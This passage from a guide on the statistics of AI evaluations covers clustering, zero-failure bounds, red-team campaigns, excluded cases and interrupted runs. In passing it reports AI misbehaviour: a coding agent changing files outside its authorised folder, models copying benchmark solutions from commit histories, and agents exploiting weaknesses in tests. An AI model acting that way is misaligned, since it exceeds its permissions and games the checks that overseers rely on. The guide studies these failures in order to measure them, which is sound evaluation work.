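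Clusters can also be less visible than repeated prompts. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, builds about 45 different questions from each rule. A model that got one question right usually got the others from that rule right, and $\rho$ was about 0.9. The design effect was therefore about 40. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for the clusters increased the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

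Extra runs of the same cases can't replace new cases, as the variance formula earlier showed. As $m$ grows, the effective number of outcomes per cluster rises toward a limit of $1/\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, even a thousand runs of one case are equivalent to fewer than two independent runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found an extreme case among language models that graded the same items repeatedly. On one test set, ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

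Evaluators should estimate $\rho$ from their own data, because it varies widely between evaluations. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, mostly to prompts that nobody else has used. Allowing for clustering by prompt barely changed the standard errors. At the invented company, a $\rho$ of 0.3 instead of 0.1 would reduce the effective sample size to 527 and widen the interval to 3.1–6.9%.

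The same correction, dividing the sample size by the design effect, would be wrong for comparing two systems on the same cases. A hard case is hard for both systems, so comparing results case by case cancels part of the variation between cases and makes the comparison more precise, while the correction would make it look less precise. *Who Gets Named* therefore applied the design effect when it compared groups of prompts but compared models within each prompt.

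### What the design effect leaves out

Calculating the design effect from the average cluster size understates the correction when cluster sizes vary, because larger clusters contribute more of the outcomes. This makes little difference for the coding agent. No user contributes more than five sessions, so with $\rho = 0.1$ the design effect can't exceed 1.4, and the interval would still round to 3.5–6.5%. It could matter a lot in a benchmark where one template supplied half the cases.

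Several methods handle the clusters directly:

- A beta-binomial model gives each cluster its own failure rate and estimates how much those rates vary.
- Generalised estimating equations (GEE) estimate the overall rate and adjust its margin of error for correlation within clusters.
- Generalised linear mixed models, which Keller and colleagues recommend for benchmarks, add a separate term for each item and can also show how much of the variation comes from each source.
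- A cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters at random from the sample, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the rate moves.

All four require knowing which outcomes belong together. An evaluator without this information can use a model to try to infer the clusters. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does this by grouping prompts whose text has similar numerical representations. It finds that the correction matters most when the prompts are strongly related and the groups differ in size. But two prompts with similar wording may test different weaknesses, so a record of the template or user each case came from is a safer basis for the analysis.

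### Reporting a count of zero

Suppose the coding agent had changed no unauthorised files in any of the 1,080 sessions. The usual formula would then give a margin of error of zero, which is absurd. The method used earlier for 520 prompts gives a 95% upper bound for any number $n$ of independent runs without a failure:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This approximation, known as the rule of three, gives 0.58% for the 520 prompts, while the exact bound is 0.57%. For the 1,080 sessions, the exact bound would be 0.28% even before allowing for clustering. At that rate, about 110 of the month's 40,000 sessions would still fail.

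An evaluator who reports only "0%" or "none observed" leaves out how high the true failure rate could be. With no failures in 60 runs, it could be as high as 4.9%, and with none in 2,100, as high as 0.14%. Kaur also calculates that a system which fails once in 1,000 runs has a 59% chance of completing 520 runs without a failure. Completing 520 runs without a failure is therefore only weak evidence that a system fails less often than once in 1,000.

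Rounding can also hide failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* notes that a 0% reported without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean zero failures. Two failures in 520 runs also round to 0%, but the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1.2%, twice as high as with no failures.

The exact bound is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for proportions. *CORE-RL* (2026) explains that the method requires independent runs with the same probability of failure. The paper evaluates control policies, which choose a system's actions, and meets this requirement by drawing new starting conditions and new random disturbances for every run. Evaluators who write ten variations on each template don't meet the requirement.

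Suppose the 520 prompts came from 52 templates, with ten prompts from each. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a beta-binomial model raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 0.82%. The design effect is 1.9, which gives an effective sample size of 274. Entering 274 in the exact (Clopper–Pearson) formula would give an upper bound of 1.09%, which is too high under this model. Kaur advises against this shortcut because the formula needs a whole number of independent runs, and an effective sample size is not a count of independent runs. The evaluator should calculate the exact interval from the original counts and, if clustering matters, report a second interval from a beta-binomial model or GEE.

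However, an evaluator cannot estimate $\rho$ from a test without failures, because identical outcomes don't show whether failures would have been concentrated in a few templates. If all the prompts from a template gave the same result, the 520 prompts would count as only 52 independent prompts, and the upper bound would be 5.6%. The evaluator therefore has to take $\rho$ from a similar test that did produce failures, or assume a cautiously high value and report it as an assumption.

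### Adaptive attacks

Dependence is even stronger when a person tries to break a system. If a red-teamer sends a hundred messages and chooses each one after reading the previous reply, the early failures determine which attacks come later, and a poor first idea can waste the whole session. The messages are therefore not a hundred cases drawn from a fixed population, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Repeating the trial means starting again with another person or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first attempt.

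If none of the hundred messages succeeds, treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 3% on the success rate per message. Treating them as one campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of campaigns that would succeed, which is nearly useless. Five campaigns without a success would lower that bound only to 45%.

Campaigns can still be useful, because a skilled attacker may be much better than a fixed set of prompts at telling a weak system from a strong one. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If unsafe models failed on 0.1% of a fixed benchmark's prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%, the benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide equally strong evidence. But if the campaign succeeded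 against 85% of acceptable models and still 90% of unsafe ones, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than a single failed campaign in the original illustration.

Evaluators can measure the 90% by running the campaign on a model known to have the weakness. The rate against acceptable models is harder to measure because someone first has to establish that those models are acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on that rate if no estimate is available.

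### Fields to report

For any frequency claim, the evaluator needs to report the exact numerator and denominator in the same unit, the number of runs per case, and how the outcomes are clustered. The record for the coding agent would look like this:

| Field | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Unit | Session |
| Numerator | 54 sessions in which the agent changed at least one file outside the authorised folder |
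| Denominator | 1,080 sessions with a clear outcome |
| Runs per case | 1 |
| Clusters | 240 users, with 4.5 outcomes each on average |
| Intra-cluster correlation | 0.1 |
| Effective sample size | 800 |
| Failure rate and 95% interval | 5.0% (3.5–6.5%), adjusted for clustering |

Kaur proposes a longer list of items to report when a test finds no failures. It includes the exact upper bound calculated from the original counts and a second bound that allows for clustering. The evaluator also names the kind of harm and the threat it stands for, describes how the testers tried to provoke it, and gives the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, which is set before the results come in. For red teaming, the list adds how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to have the weakness and against an acceptable one.

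## Recording which cases were excluded

The evaluator drew 1,200 sessions for the coding agent, but the denominator in the record is 1,080. Of the 120 missing sessions, the agent attempted 20, but nobody could class those attempts as failures or non-failures. The evaluator excluded the other 100 before the agent attempted them because their code repositories (the project files and their history) could not be rebuilt.

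Those 100 exclusions bias the result only if the agent would have failed in them at a different rate. Let $w$ be the share of drawn cases that the evaluator excluded, $p_k$ the failure rate among the cases kept, and $p_x$ the rate that the excluded cases would have had. The rate for all drawn cases is then

$$p = p_k + w\,(p_x - p_k).$$

Here $w$ is 100/1,200, or 8.3%. If 15% of the excluded sessions and 5% of the rest would fail, the overall rate is 5.8%. Over the month's 40,000 sessions, that is about 330 more failures than the 2,000 expected at a 5% rate. If 30% of the excluded sessions would fail, the overall rate is 7.1%.

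Nobody knows $p_x$, but 15% is plausible if the sessions that can't be rebuilt are the more complicated ones. If the logs of the original sessions record which files the agent changed, the evaluator can check whether the excluded sessions were more complicated by comparing those 100 with the other 1,100.

### Counting from cases drawn to cases counted

Medical researchers report this kind of loss in a flow diagram. *CONSORT 2025 flow diagram* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides a template as part of CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting randomised trials. The template covers enrolment, treatment, follow-up and analysis. At each stage, researchers record how many participants remained, how many they lost and why. The checklist in the *CONSORT 2025 statement* also includes all losses and exclusions after randomisation, with reasons.

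Two of CONSORT's rules apply directly to AI evaluations. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* separates participants the researchers lost track of from those they chose to exclude, which matches the distinction between missing outcomes and exclusions. It also rejects "protocol deviation" as a sufficient reason for an exclusion and asks for the nature of the deviation. "Invalid run" and "technical issue" are equally uninformative reasons for excluding a case from an AI evaluation.

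*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes the number of people turned away before randomisation as arguably less important than the other counts, because it affects how far a trial's result extends to other patients but not whether the comparison between the two treatment groups is valid. But a frequency claim is about the whole target population, so cases lost before the first run matter as much as those lost later. Trial reports often leave out these early exclusions. Of the 236 published diagrams examined in *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials*, 98% gave the number of people randomised, but only 57% gave the number excluded for not meeting the trial's criteria.

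Survey researchers have a closer model, because they also estimate proportions in a population. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) publishes standard codes for what happened to each person or address in a sample. Under AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023), every case ends up in exactly one of four categories: completed interviews, eligible cases without an interview, cases of unknown eligibility, and ineligible cases. The four totals must therefore add up to the number drawn. Applied to the coding agent, the count looks like this:

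| Step | Left out | Reason | Remaining | AAPOR category of those left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the session log | – | – | 1,200 | – |
| Checked against the target population | 0 | Duplicate, or outside the target | 1,200 | Ineligible |
| Repository rebuilt | 100 | Rebuild failed | 1,100 | Eligible, no interview |
| Attempted by the agent and graded | 20 | No clear outcome | 1,080 | Eligible, no interview |

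The last column shows which losses can bias the rate. Removing a session from the wrong month doesn't change what the rate measures, because that session never belonged in the denominator. But a session that the evaluator can't rebuild is still one of the 40,000, so leaving it out can bias the rate. The evaluator can either keep the original target and discuss how the 100 sessions might have changed the result, or restrict the claim to sessions with repositories that can be rebuilt, which are about 92% of the month's sessions.

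If it is unclear whether a case belongs to the target, AAPOR advises treating it as eligible or possibly eligible. Survey researchers sometimes estimate what share of these cases is eligible, but AAPOR's *Estimating the Eligibility Status of Cases with Unknown Eligibility* (2025) warns that the assumption they choose can significantly change the final rates. An evaluator with many doubtful sessions should therefore report the failure rate both with and without them.

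The agent's evaluation has a clear outcome for 90% of the cases drawn, the equivalent of a survey's response rate. This figure alone doesn't show how large the bias is. Losing 8.3% of the cases doesn't bias the measured failure rate if they would have failed as often as the rest, but losing 1% lowers it by almost a full percentage point if all of them were failures.

### Setting the rules before the runs

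An exclusion rule needs to be specific enough for two people to apply it in the same way. For example, "Exclude a session if the build script fails twice on the code saved when the session began" leaves very little room for judgement, unlike "Exclude unusable repositories". The evaluator writes and dates the rules before the first run and records any later amendment in the change log.

It is safest to apply an exclusion rule before the system attempts the case, because no outcome can influence the decision yet. The coding agent's evaluator can try to rebuild every repository first. For a benchmark with known solutions, the evaluator can submit the correct solution and check whether the grader accepts it. If the grader rejects it, the fault lies with the case or the test environment. Faults found only after the runs should be judged by reviewers who can see the case but not how the system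 did on it.

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main tests of coding ability, by screening problems from the original SWE-bench, which took bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the description and the code, and succeeds if its changes pass a set of hidden tests. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was, and from 0 to 3 on how unfair its tests were. If any of the three gave a 2 or a 3, or reported another major fault, OpenAI dropped the problem.

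The rule didn't depend on whether any model had solved the problem, and OpenAI published the rating instructions and the ratings. The rule removed 68.3% of the problems, which left about 539. To get down to 500, OpenAI kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and chose the rest at random.

After such heavy filtering, the set no longer represents the original problems. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the old one. Part of the increase may have come from an easier mix, since the share of problems that would take a developer more than an hour fell from about 22% to 9%. OpenAI compared scores within each level of difficulty and found that they had also risen, most clearly on the easier problems. This suggests that the filter removed impossible problems. However, the higher score applies only to clearly described problems with fair tests, and programmers also give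 agents vaguely described problems.

### Which exclusions are risky

Duplicates are usually the least worrying exclusions. A session logged twice by mistake has twice the normal chance of selection, so the evaluator should remove the extra entry before drawing the sample. But if two users type the same request, both count as uses, and dropping one would make common requests look rarer than they are.

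Removing cases outside the target is also safe if the rule uses only facts that were fixed before the run. Survey researchers choose a "status day" on which they determine each person's eligibility. For the coding agent, evaluators could assign each session to a month by its start time.

Excluding cases that can't be run is riskier, because the technical problem may be related to how hard the case is. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) reported that GPT-4.1 had solved 54.6% of SWE-bench Verified, leaving out 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions could not run on OpenAI's infrastructure. It listed all 23 by name and calculated that the score would be 52.1% if the model got no credit for them ($54.6\% \times 477/500 = 52.1\%$). If the model had solved all 23, it would have scored 56.7%. (The next section gives the general formula for such bounds.) OpenAI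 has since abandoned the benchmark, but the disclosure is still a good example.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, according to the research organisation Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the score as 74.9%, which would fall to 71.5% if the other 23 problems were counted as unsolved. Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models, after fixing the ones that wouldn't run. Developers therefore reported scores on the same benchmark with three different denominators, and a lead of two or three points could come from the choice of problems.

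Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems, some because their tests need network access, and it checked how much this affects scores. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on a public leaderboard that used all 500, and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solves everything except those 16. Epoch AI expects the real effect to be much smaller, because at least one earlier run had solved 11 of them.

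Replacing cases that won't run restores the sample size, but the sample still lacks cases of that kind. If the coding agent's evaluator had drawn another 100 sessions and reported only the final 1,200, readers would not know that about one session in 12 could not be rebuilt. The flow count should list any replacements as extra draws.

Deciding which cases are faulty takes more judgement. A vague task description is a fault in a benchmark if the hidden tests accept only one interpretation. In a sample of real sessions, vague requests are part of the use the evaluator wants to measure, and excluding them could remove many of the failures. A sampled session is faulty only if the evaluator made a mistake, such as restoring the wrong version of the code or recording the wrong folder as authorised.

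A contaminated case is one that the system saw during training, perhaps with its solution, so including it tends to make failures look too rare. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each SWE-bench Verified problem for up to 15 turns. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. But a model may have seen a problem without reproducing its details when questioned. Contaminated cases differ between models, so an evaluator comparing two models should drop a case for both if either has seen it.

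The riskiest exclusions remove runs because of something the system did. Suppose an agent crashes 12 of an evaluation's 1,200 runs by deleting files it needed, and the evaluator discards these as infrastructure errors. If the other runs have a failure rate of 5%, the true rate is almost 6%. Clinical trials have a similar problem, because patients may miss a follow-up appointment when their illness worsens or the treatment harms them. Epoch AI avoids one version of this problem by grading the work as it stands when a model exceeds the limit on how much text it may process, instead of dropping the run. An evaluator can keep a run with an unclear outcome in the total and record the outcome as missing, but shouldn't exclude the run for a reason that depends on the system's behaviour.

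### Reviewing only the failures

Even a sensible rule for excluding faulty cases gives a biased failure rate if the evaluator looks for faults only among the failures. Checking only the failures is tempting because there are few of them, and because a developer who doubts a bad result has an obvious reason to inspect it.

Suppose a system fails in 50 of 1,000 cases, and 10% of the cases are faulty regardless of outcome. About five of the failures and 95 of the 950 non-failures then come from faulty cases. An evaluator who reviews only the failures will exclude five cases and report 45 failures in 995, or 4.5%. An evaluator who reviews every case will exclude 100 and report 45 failures in 900, or 5.0%. Reviewing only the failures lowers the reported rate by about a tenth, even though every excluded case was faulty. If 30% of the cases were faulty, reviewing only the failures would give 3.6%.

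In practice, faults often cause failures. Suppose that 40 of the 100 faulty cases and 45 of the 900 sound ones count as failures. The unreviewed rate is 8.5%, well above the true 5.0%. Reviewing only the failures removes the 40 faulty ones and gives 45 in 960, or 4.7%, which is closer to the true rate but too low.

The evaluator can remove the bias without reviewing all 950 non-failures. In the original example, a random fifth of them, or 190, would contain about 19 faulty cases, which suggests about 95 among all 950. The estimated failure rate is again 45 in 900, or 5%, but it takes 240 reviews instead of 1,000. Because the number of faults found varies by chance, the estimate would typically fall between about 4.8% and 5.2%. The evaluator should mix the two groups and hide the outcomes from reviewers, so that they don't look harder for faults in the failures.

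Checking non-failures can also reveal successes that shouldn't count. SWE-Bench Pro is a newer coding benchmark that OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (their records of past changes). Reviewing only failures would miss these runs. But looking only for suspicious successes introduces the opposite bias, making the failure rate too high.

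### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of an audit. OpenAI's model o3 had attempted the benchmark's problems 64 times, and the audit covered the 138 that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

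They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the problem description. Another 26 had tests for features missing from the description, and the remaining seven had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to a set of problems that OpenAI selected because o3 often failed them. The share of faulty problems among all 500 is at least 16.4%, which is what it would be if none of the other 362 were faulty. That minimum is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had previously estimated, though OpenAI and Epoch AI may have applied different standards.

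Faults are probably rarer among the other 362 problems, since a test that rejects correct solutions would usually have stopped o3 as well. But a model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description omitted, and the software version that introduced it. If o3 had memorized similar details, it could have solved some faulty problems consistently, and the audit would have missed them.

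Removing the 82 problems and recalculating the scores would therefore be a one-sided correction, because faulty problems that o3 solved would stay in the count, mostly as successes. It could also favour o3 over a model that fails on different problems, because nobody reviewed the problems that only the other model failed. Starting from failures is an efficient way to find faults, and the 82 are good evidence that scores on the benchmark were unreliable. To estimate the share of faulty problems in all 500, OpenAI would also need to review a random sample of the other 362. If it sampled 60 and all were sound, the upper bound on the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark would be about 20%.

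SWE-Bench Pro soon had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of every task, which found that 15–24% were unsolvable. That range depends on one auditor's judgement of what a model could reasonably solve.

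## Handling runs that give no clear outcome

The coding agent attempted 1,100 sessions and finished 1,000. In 50 of the finished sessions, it changed at least one file outside the authorised folder. It refused the user's request in 40 sessions and ran out of time in another 40, and the test machine crashed during the remaining 20. The evaluator could count each of the 100 unfinished sessions as a failure or a non-failure, treat its outcome as missing, or drop it.

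The choice depends on whether the same thing would have happened in use. If the agent would also have refused a real user, the refusal is one of its outcomes, and the evaluator has to class it. If the test itself cut the run short, nobody knows how the session would have gone, and the outcome is missing. Most kinds of interruption can be either:

| What happened | It would also happen in use if... | It comes from the test if... |
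|---|---|---|
| Refusal | the agent declines such requests from users | something odd in the rebuilt files prompted it |
| Limit on time or on tokens (the amount of text processed) | users' sessions stop at the same limit | users have a longer limit or none |
| Crash | the agent filled the disk or deleted a file it needed | the test machine had an unrelated fault |
| Provider error | users meet the same outages | the evaluator sent too many requests at once |
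| Unreadable answer | users' software couldn't read it either | only the grading program needs that format |
| Blocked output | the filter is part of the product | the filter applies only to the evaluator's account |
| Exploitation of the test | the agent also games users' own checks | the weakness exists only in the test |

How to classify an unclear outcome that belongs in the count depends on which failure is being measured. *EffGen* (2026), which tests small models as agents, counts any query that takes more than five minutes as a failure. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) also counts timeouts, exhausted step limits and unhandled tool errors as failures, which makes sense because it studies how well agents cope with faulty tools. Neither rule would suit the company, because running out of time doesn't mean the agent changed the wrong file.

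A refusal is not a failure if the company is counting unauthorised changes, but it is if the company is counting unfinished jobs. An agent that refused every request would never change a file without permission, so the evaluator should report the number of refusals alongside the failure rate. The evaluator also needs a reliable way to recognise refusals. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used a language model to grade answers to safety benchmarks. Replacing that model with a program that looks for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

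It can be hard to tell whether the agent or the infrastructure caused a crash. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of the same Claude model with six settings for memory and processing power on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. When the system stopped any run that exceeded the recommended amount, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% when there was no cap. Some runs ended because of a momentary spike in memory use, but the agent's choices also mattered. On one statistics task, some models started installing a large collection of software packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch, which needed much less memory. Because the label "infrastructure error" covers both a passing spike and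 a wasteful approach, the evaluator should record what used up the memory.

### Deciding before the first run

In clinical trials, some patients stop taking a drug, switch to another one or die before the final measurement. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), asks researchers to decide how to treat such events before they design the trial. ICH is an international council that writes common guidelines for drug regulators and manufacturers.

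The addendum calls the quantity that a trial sets out to estimate its "estimand". An intercurrent event, such as a cancer patient switching drugs, happens after treatment begins and affects what the measurements mean or whether they exist. Missing data are measurements that would have been meaningful but that nobody collected, for example because the trial ended before a patient's outcome was known.

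ICH lists five strategies for intercurrent events. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* illustrates them with a trial of a pain treatment in which some patients take an extra painkiller against the rules. Applied to that trial and to a coding agent that reaches its time limit, the strategies are:

- **Treatment policy:** use the outcome regardless of the event. The researchers record the patient's pain score as it is, and the evaluator checks the files as the agent left them.
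- **Hypothetical:** estimate what would have happened without the event, such as the pain score without the extra painkiller or the agent's changes if it had had more time.
- **Composite:** make the event part of the outcome, for example by giving the patient the worst possible score or counting the timeout as a failure.
- **While on treatment:** count only what happened before the event, such as the pain scores up to the first extra painkiller or the files changed before the limit.
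- **Principal stratum:** limit the claim to patients who would never need the extra painkiller, or to sessions that the agent would always finish in time.

For an agent that does nothing after the limit, the treatment policy and while-on-treatment strategies give the same result. *The estimands framework*, an introduction to the addendum, says that the treatment policy strategy can show how a treatment performs in routine practice if the intercurrent event would occur there too. That condition is the same test as asking whether an interruption would happen in use.

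The principal stratum strategy is easy to misapply. ICH warns against simply comparing the patients who had no intercurrent event on one treatment with those who had none on the other, since the two groups may contain different kinds of patients. Comparing two agents on the runs that each finished has the same problem. If agent A finishes the hard sessions and agent B times out on them, only A's failure rate includes those sessions.

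ICH also recommends planning how to record the reasons for missing data. A patient listed as "lost to follow-up" may have stopped treatment because it wasn't working, which is an intercurrent event. Similarly, a run listed as "crashed" may have crashed because the agent filled the disk.

The boundary isn't always clear, even in medicine. ICH's training material classes a patient's withdrawal from a trial as a source of missing data, not an intercurrent event. But EIWG (2025), a working group on estimands, was still asking ICH to explain what it means for a measurement not to "exist", and whether this covers a missed appointment as well as a patient's death. Evaluators will also meet unclear cases, such as an outage that affects users less often than it affected the test. Treating these as missing is safest because it keeps the uncertainty visible in the result.

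For the coding agent, the evaluator wrote three rules before the first run. A refusal counts as a non-failure if the agent changed no files outside the folder. A run that reaches the time limit is classified by the files the agent had changed by then, because the company's software stops real sessions at the same limit. If a crash destroys the record of changed files, the outcome is missing.

Under these rules, all 40 refusals counted as non-failures. The agent had changed a file outside the folder in four of the 40 timed-out runs, and the 20 crashes left no usable record. That gives 54 failures in 1,080 classed runs, or 5.0%. Among the 1,040 classed runs in which the agent didn't refuse, the rate is 5.2%, which measures how often the agent fails when it takes on the work.

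### What dropping a run assumes

As with exclusions, dropping the 20 crashed runs is safe only if the agent would have failed in them at the usual rate. Statisticians distinguish three assumptions about missing outcomes, from the strongest to the weakest:

- **Missing completely at random:** the loss has nothing to do with the run. A disk fault that wipes 20 records at random would qualify.
- **Missing at random:** the loss may depend on something the evaluator has recorded, such as the length of the session. But among sessions of the same length, failures are no more likely to be lost than non-failures.
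- **Missing not at random:** the loss depends on the outcome itself, even among runs that otherwise look alike. An agent that overwrites a system file, for example, may both commit a failure and crash the machine.

Simply dropping incomplete runs generally relies on the strongest assumption. Suppose another evaluation has 800 short runs, of which 3% are failures, and 200 long runs, of which 15% are failures. That makes 54 failures in 1,000 runs, or 5.4%. If half the long runs are lost at random, the remaining runs contain 39 failures in 900, or 4.3%. The evaluator can correct this by counting each surviving long run twice, which brings the rate back to 5.4%.

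But suppose failures among the long runs were more likely to be lost, so that 20 of the 30 failures and 80 of the 170 non-failures disappeared. The remaining runs would then give a failure rate of 3.8%, and counting each remaining long run twice would raise it only to 4.4%. That would still be too low, but nobody could tell from the surviving records.

Missing outcomes often come from long and difficult runs, which are more likely to reach a limit and have more time to crash or be interrupted by something unrelated to the task, such as a power cut. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark in which agents judge scientific ideas, found that runs were incomplete mainly because agents got stuck in loops or used up their budgets. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the tasks that crashed under the strictest limits would have failed anyway.

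Dropping runs that give no clear outcome makes a system look better at the tasks than it is. If a model solved the task in 60% of all runs and another 5.8% crashed before solving it, dropping the crashes would raise its score to 63.7%. ICH makes a similar point about patients who stop treatment and are no longer observed: assuming that their outcomes resemble those of patients who continued "will often be implausible".

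### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can avoid these assumptions by calculating how much the missing outcomes could matter. If $n$ runs belong in the count, $k$ are known failures and $m$ have missing outcomes, the failure rate in the sample must lie between

$$\frac{k}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+m}{n}.$$

The lower bound assumes that none of the missing runs would have been failures, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have been. The 52.1% and 56.7% calculated earlier for GPT-4.1 are the same kind of bounds, but on the success rate. The bounds are $m/n$ apart, so a larger test won't narrow the gap if the same share of outcomes is missing.

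If the coding agent's evaluator had treated all 100 interrupted runs as missing, the bounds on the failure rate would have been 50/1,100 and 150/1,100 (4.5–13.6%). Classifying the refusals and timeouts leaves only the 20 crashes missing, which narrows the bounds to 54/1,100 and 74/1,100 (4.9–6.7%). Dropping all 100 runs would have given 50 failures in 1,000, the same as the 5.0% headline rate, so readers can't tell from that rate alone how the evaluator handled the interrupted runs.

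The bounds don't include random error. A cautious range that covers both random error and missing outcomes runs from the bottom of the 95% interval around the lower bound to the top of the 95% interval around the upper bound. Allowing for clustering as before, this range is 3.4–8.5%, compared with 3.5–6.5% when the missing outcomes are ignored. Both ranges describe only sessions that the evaluator could rebuild, so the 100 sessions excluded before the runs need a separate allowance.

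The worst case may be unrealistic, so it helps to ask how bad the missing runs would have to be to change a decision. ICH calls this a tipping point analysis. If the company wants a failure rate below 6% in the sample, the agent would miss that target only if at least 12 of the 20 crashed runs were failures. That would be a rate of 60%, compared with 5% in the other runs. This is unlikely unless the agent's unauthorised changes tend to cause crashes.

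When many outcomes are missing, the bounds may be too wide to be useful. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed how runs on Terminal-Bench end, but left out those with infrastructure errors, about 27% of the total. If an agent passed half of the remaining runs, its pass rate over all runs could be between 36.5% and 63.5%. The true uncertainty is probably much smaller, because the errors included problems such as failed logins, which reveal little about the agent. A count of errors by cause and by agent would let readers judge this.

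### No failure before the limit

The evaluator found no unauthorised change in 36 of the coding agent's timed-out runs, but the agent might still have made one before finishing the job. It had already made such a change in 10% of the timed-out runs, twice the rate in the runs it finished, and more time would have given it more chances to change the wrong file.

Counting the 36 runs as non-failures is therefore right only for a claim about sessions with that limit. If users had no limit, or usually told the agent to continue when it stopped, the outcomes of the 36 runs would be missing too. The upper bound would then be (54 + 36 + 20)/1,100, or 10.0%. The 5.0% rate may not hold if a company raises its limit.

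The effect of extra time on results varies between benchmarks. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Terminal-Bench grades the agent's work as it stands at the time limit, and 11.8% of timed-out runs passed, so counting every timeout as a failure would have misclassified those runs.

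With the usual limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one harness than with another. Extending the limits to as much as 32 times their normal length closed most of that gap and reduced a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points. Much of the difference was therefore in speed, so the original scores were a misleading measure of what the model can do with each harness.

*AgenticDataBench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, found no benefit from raising its limits. Fewer than 0.6% of its tasks exceeded the overall limits, and raising those limits mostly prolonged unproductive loops. Allowing more time for individual steps didn't significantly improve scores either. However, the rerun sampled at most ten failed tasks, so it could have missed a modest benefit. An evaluator who is unsure how to interpret timeouts can similarly rerun a random sample of them with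 a longer limit.

### Retries and imputation

An evaluator can rerun an interrupted case instead of reporting bounds. This works well if the cause lies outside the system, such as a failed login, but it is risky if the system's own behaviour helped cause the interruption, because the system then gets another chance after a bad attempt.

*HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with personal files, reruns a case after an empty or unreadable answer, certain tool failures or a hard timeout. It never reruns a case just because the answer is wrong, so retries can't turn wrong answers into correct ones. But a poor attempt can also cause a timeout.

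Suppose an agent takes a risky route in 20% of its attempts at a case. That route always leads to an unauthorised change, and half the time it also makes the run hang, leaving no record. Of every 100 attempts, 80 finish safely, 10 finish with a recorded failure and 10 hang. Retrying until a run finishes gives a failure rate of 10/90, or 11%, when the true rate is 20%. Retries keep difficult cases in the sample, but they don't correct the bias from losing failed attempts at those cases.

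*AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that work with files and other software, doesn't retry tasks automatically, so refusals, unfinished tasks and unsafe outcomes stay in its results. But when an evaluator resumes an interrupted batch, the software reuses an earlier result only if the run had no error and the safety verdict was conclusive. If the other cases run again, resuming is also a form of retry. A report should give the number of first attempts that had no outcome, the reasons, and the results with and without the reruns.

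Retries within a run also need scrutiny. *EffGen* allows two or three retries for failed tool calls, depending on the type of task, and doesn't penalise them in its accuracy score. The score is a fair guide to performance in use only if the product also retries failed calls.

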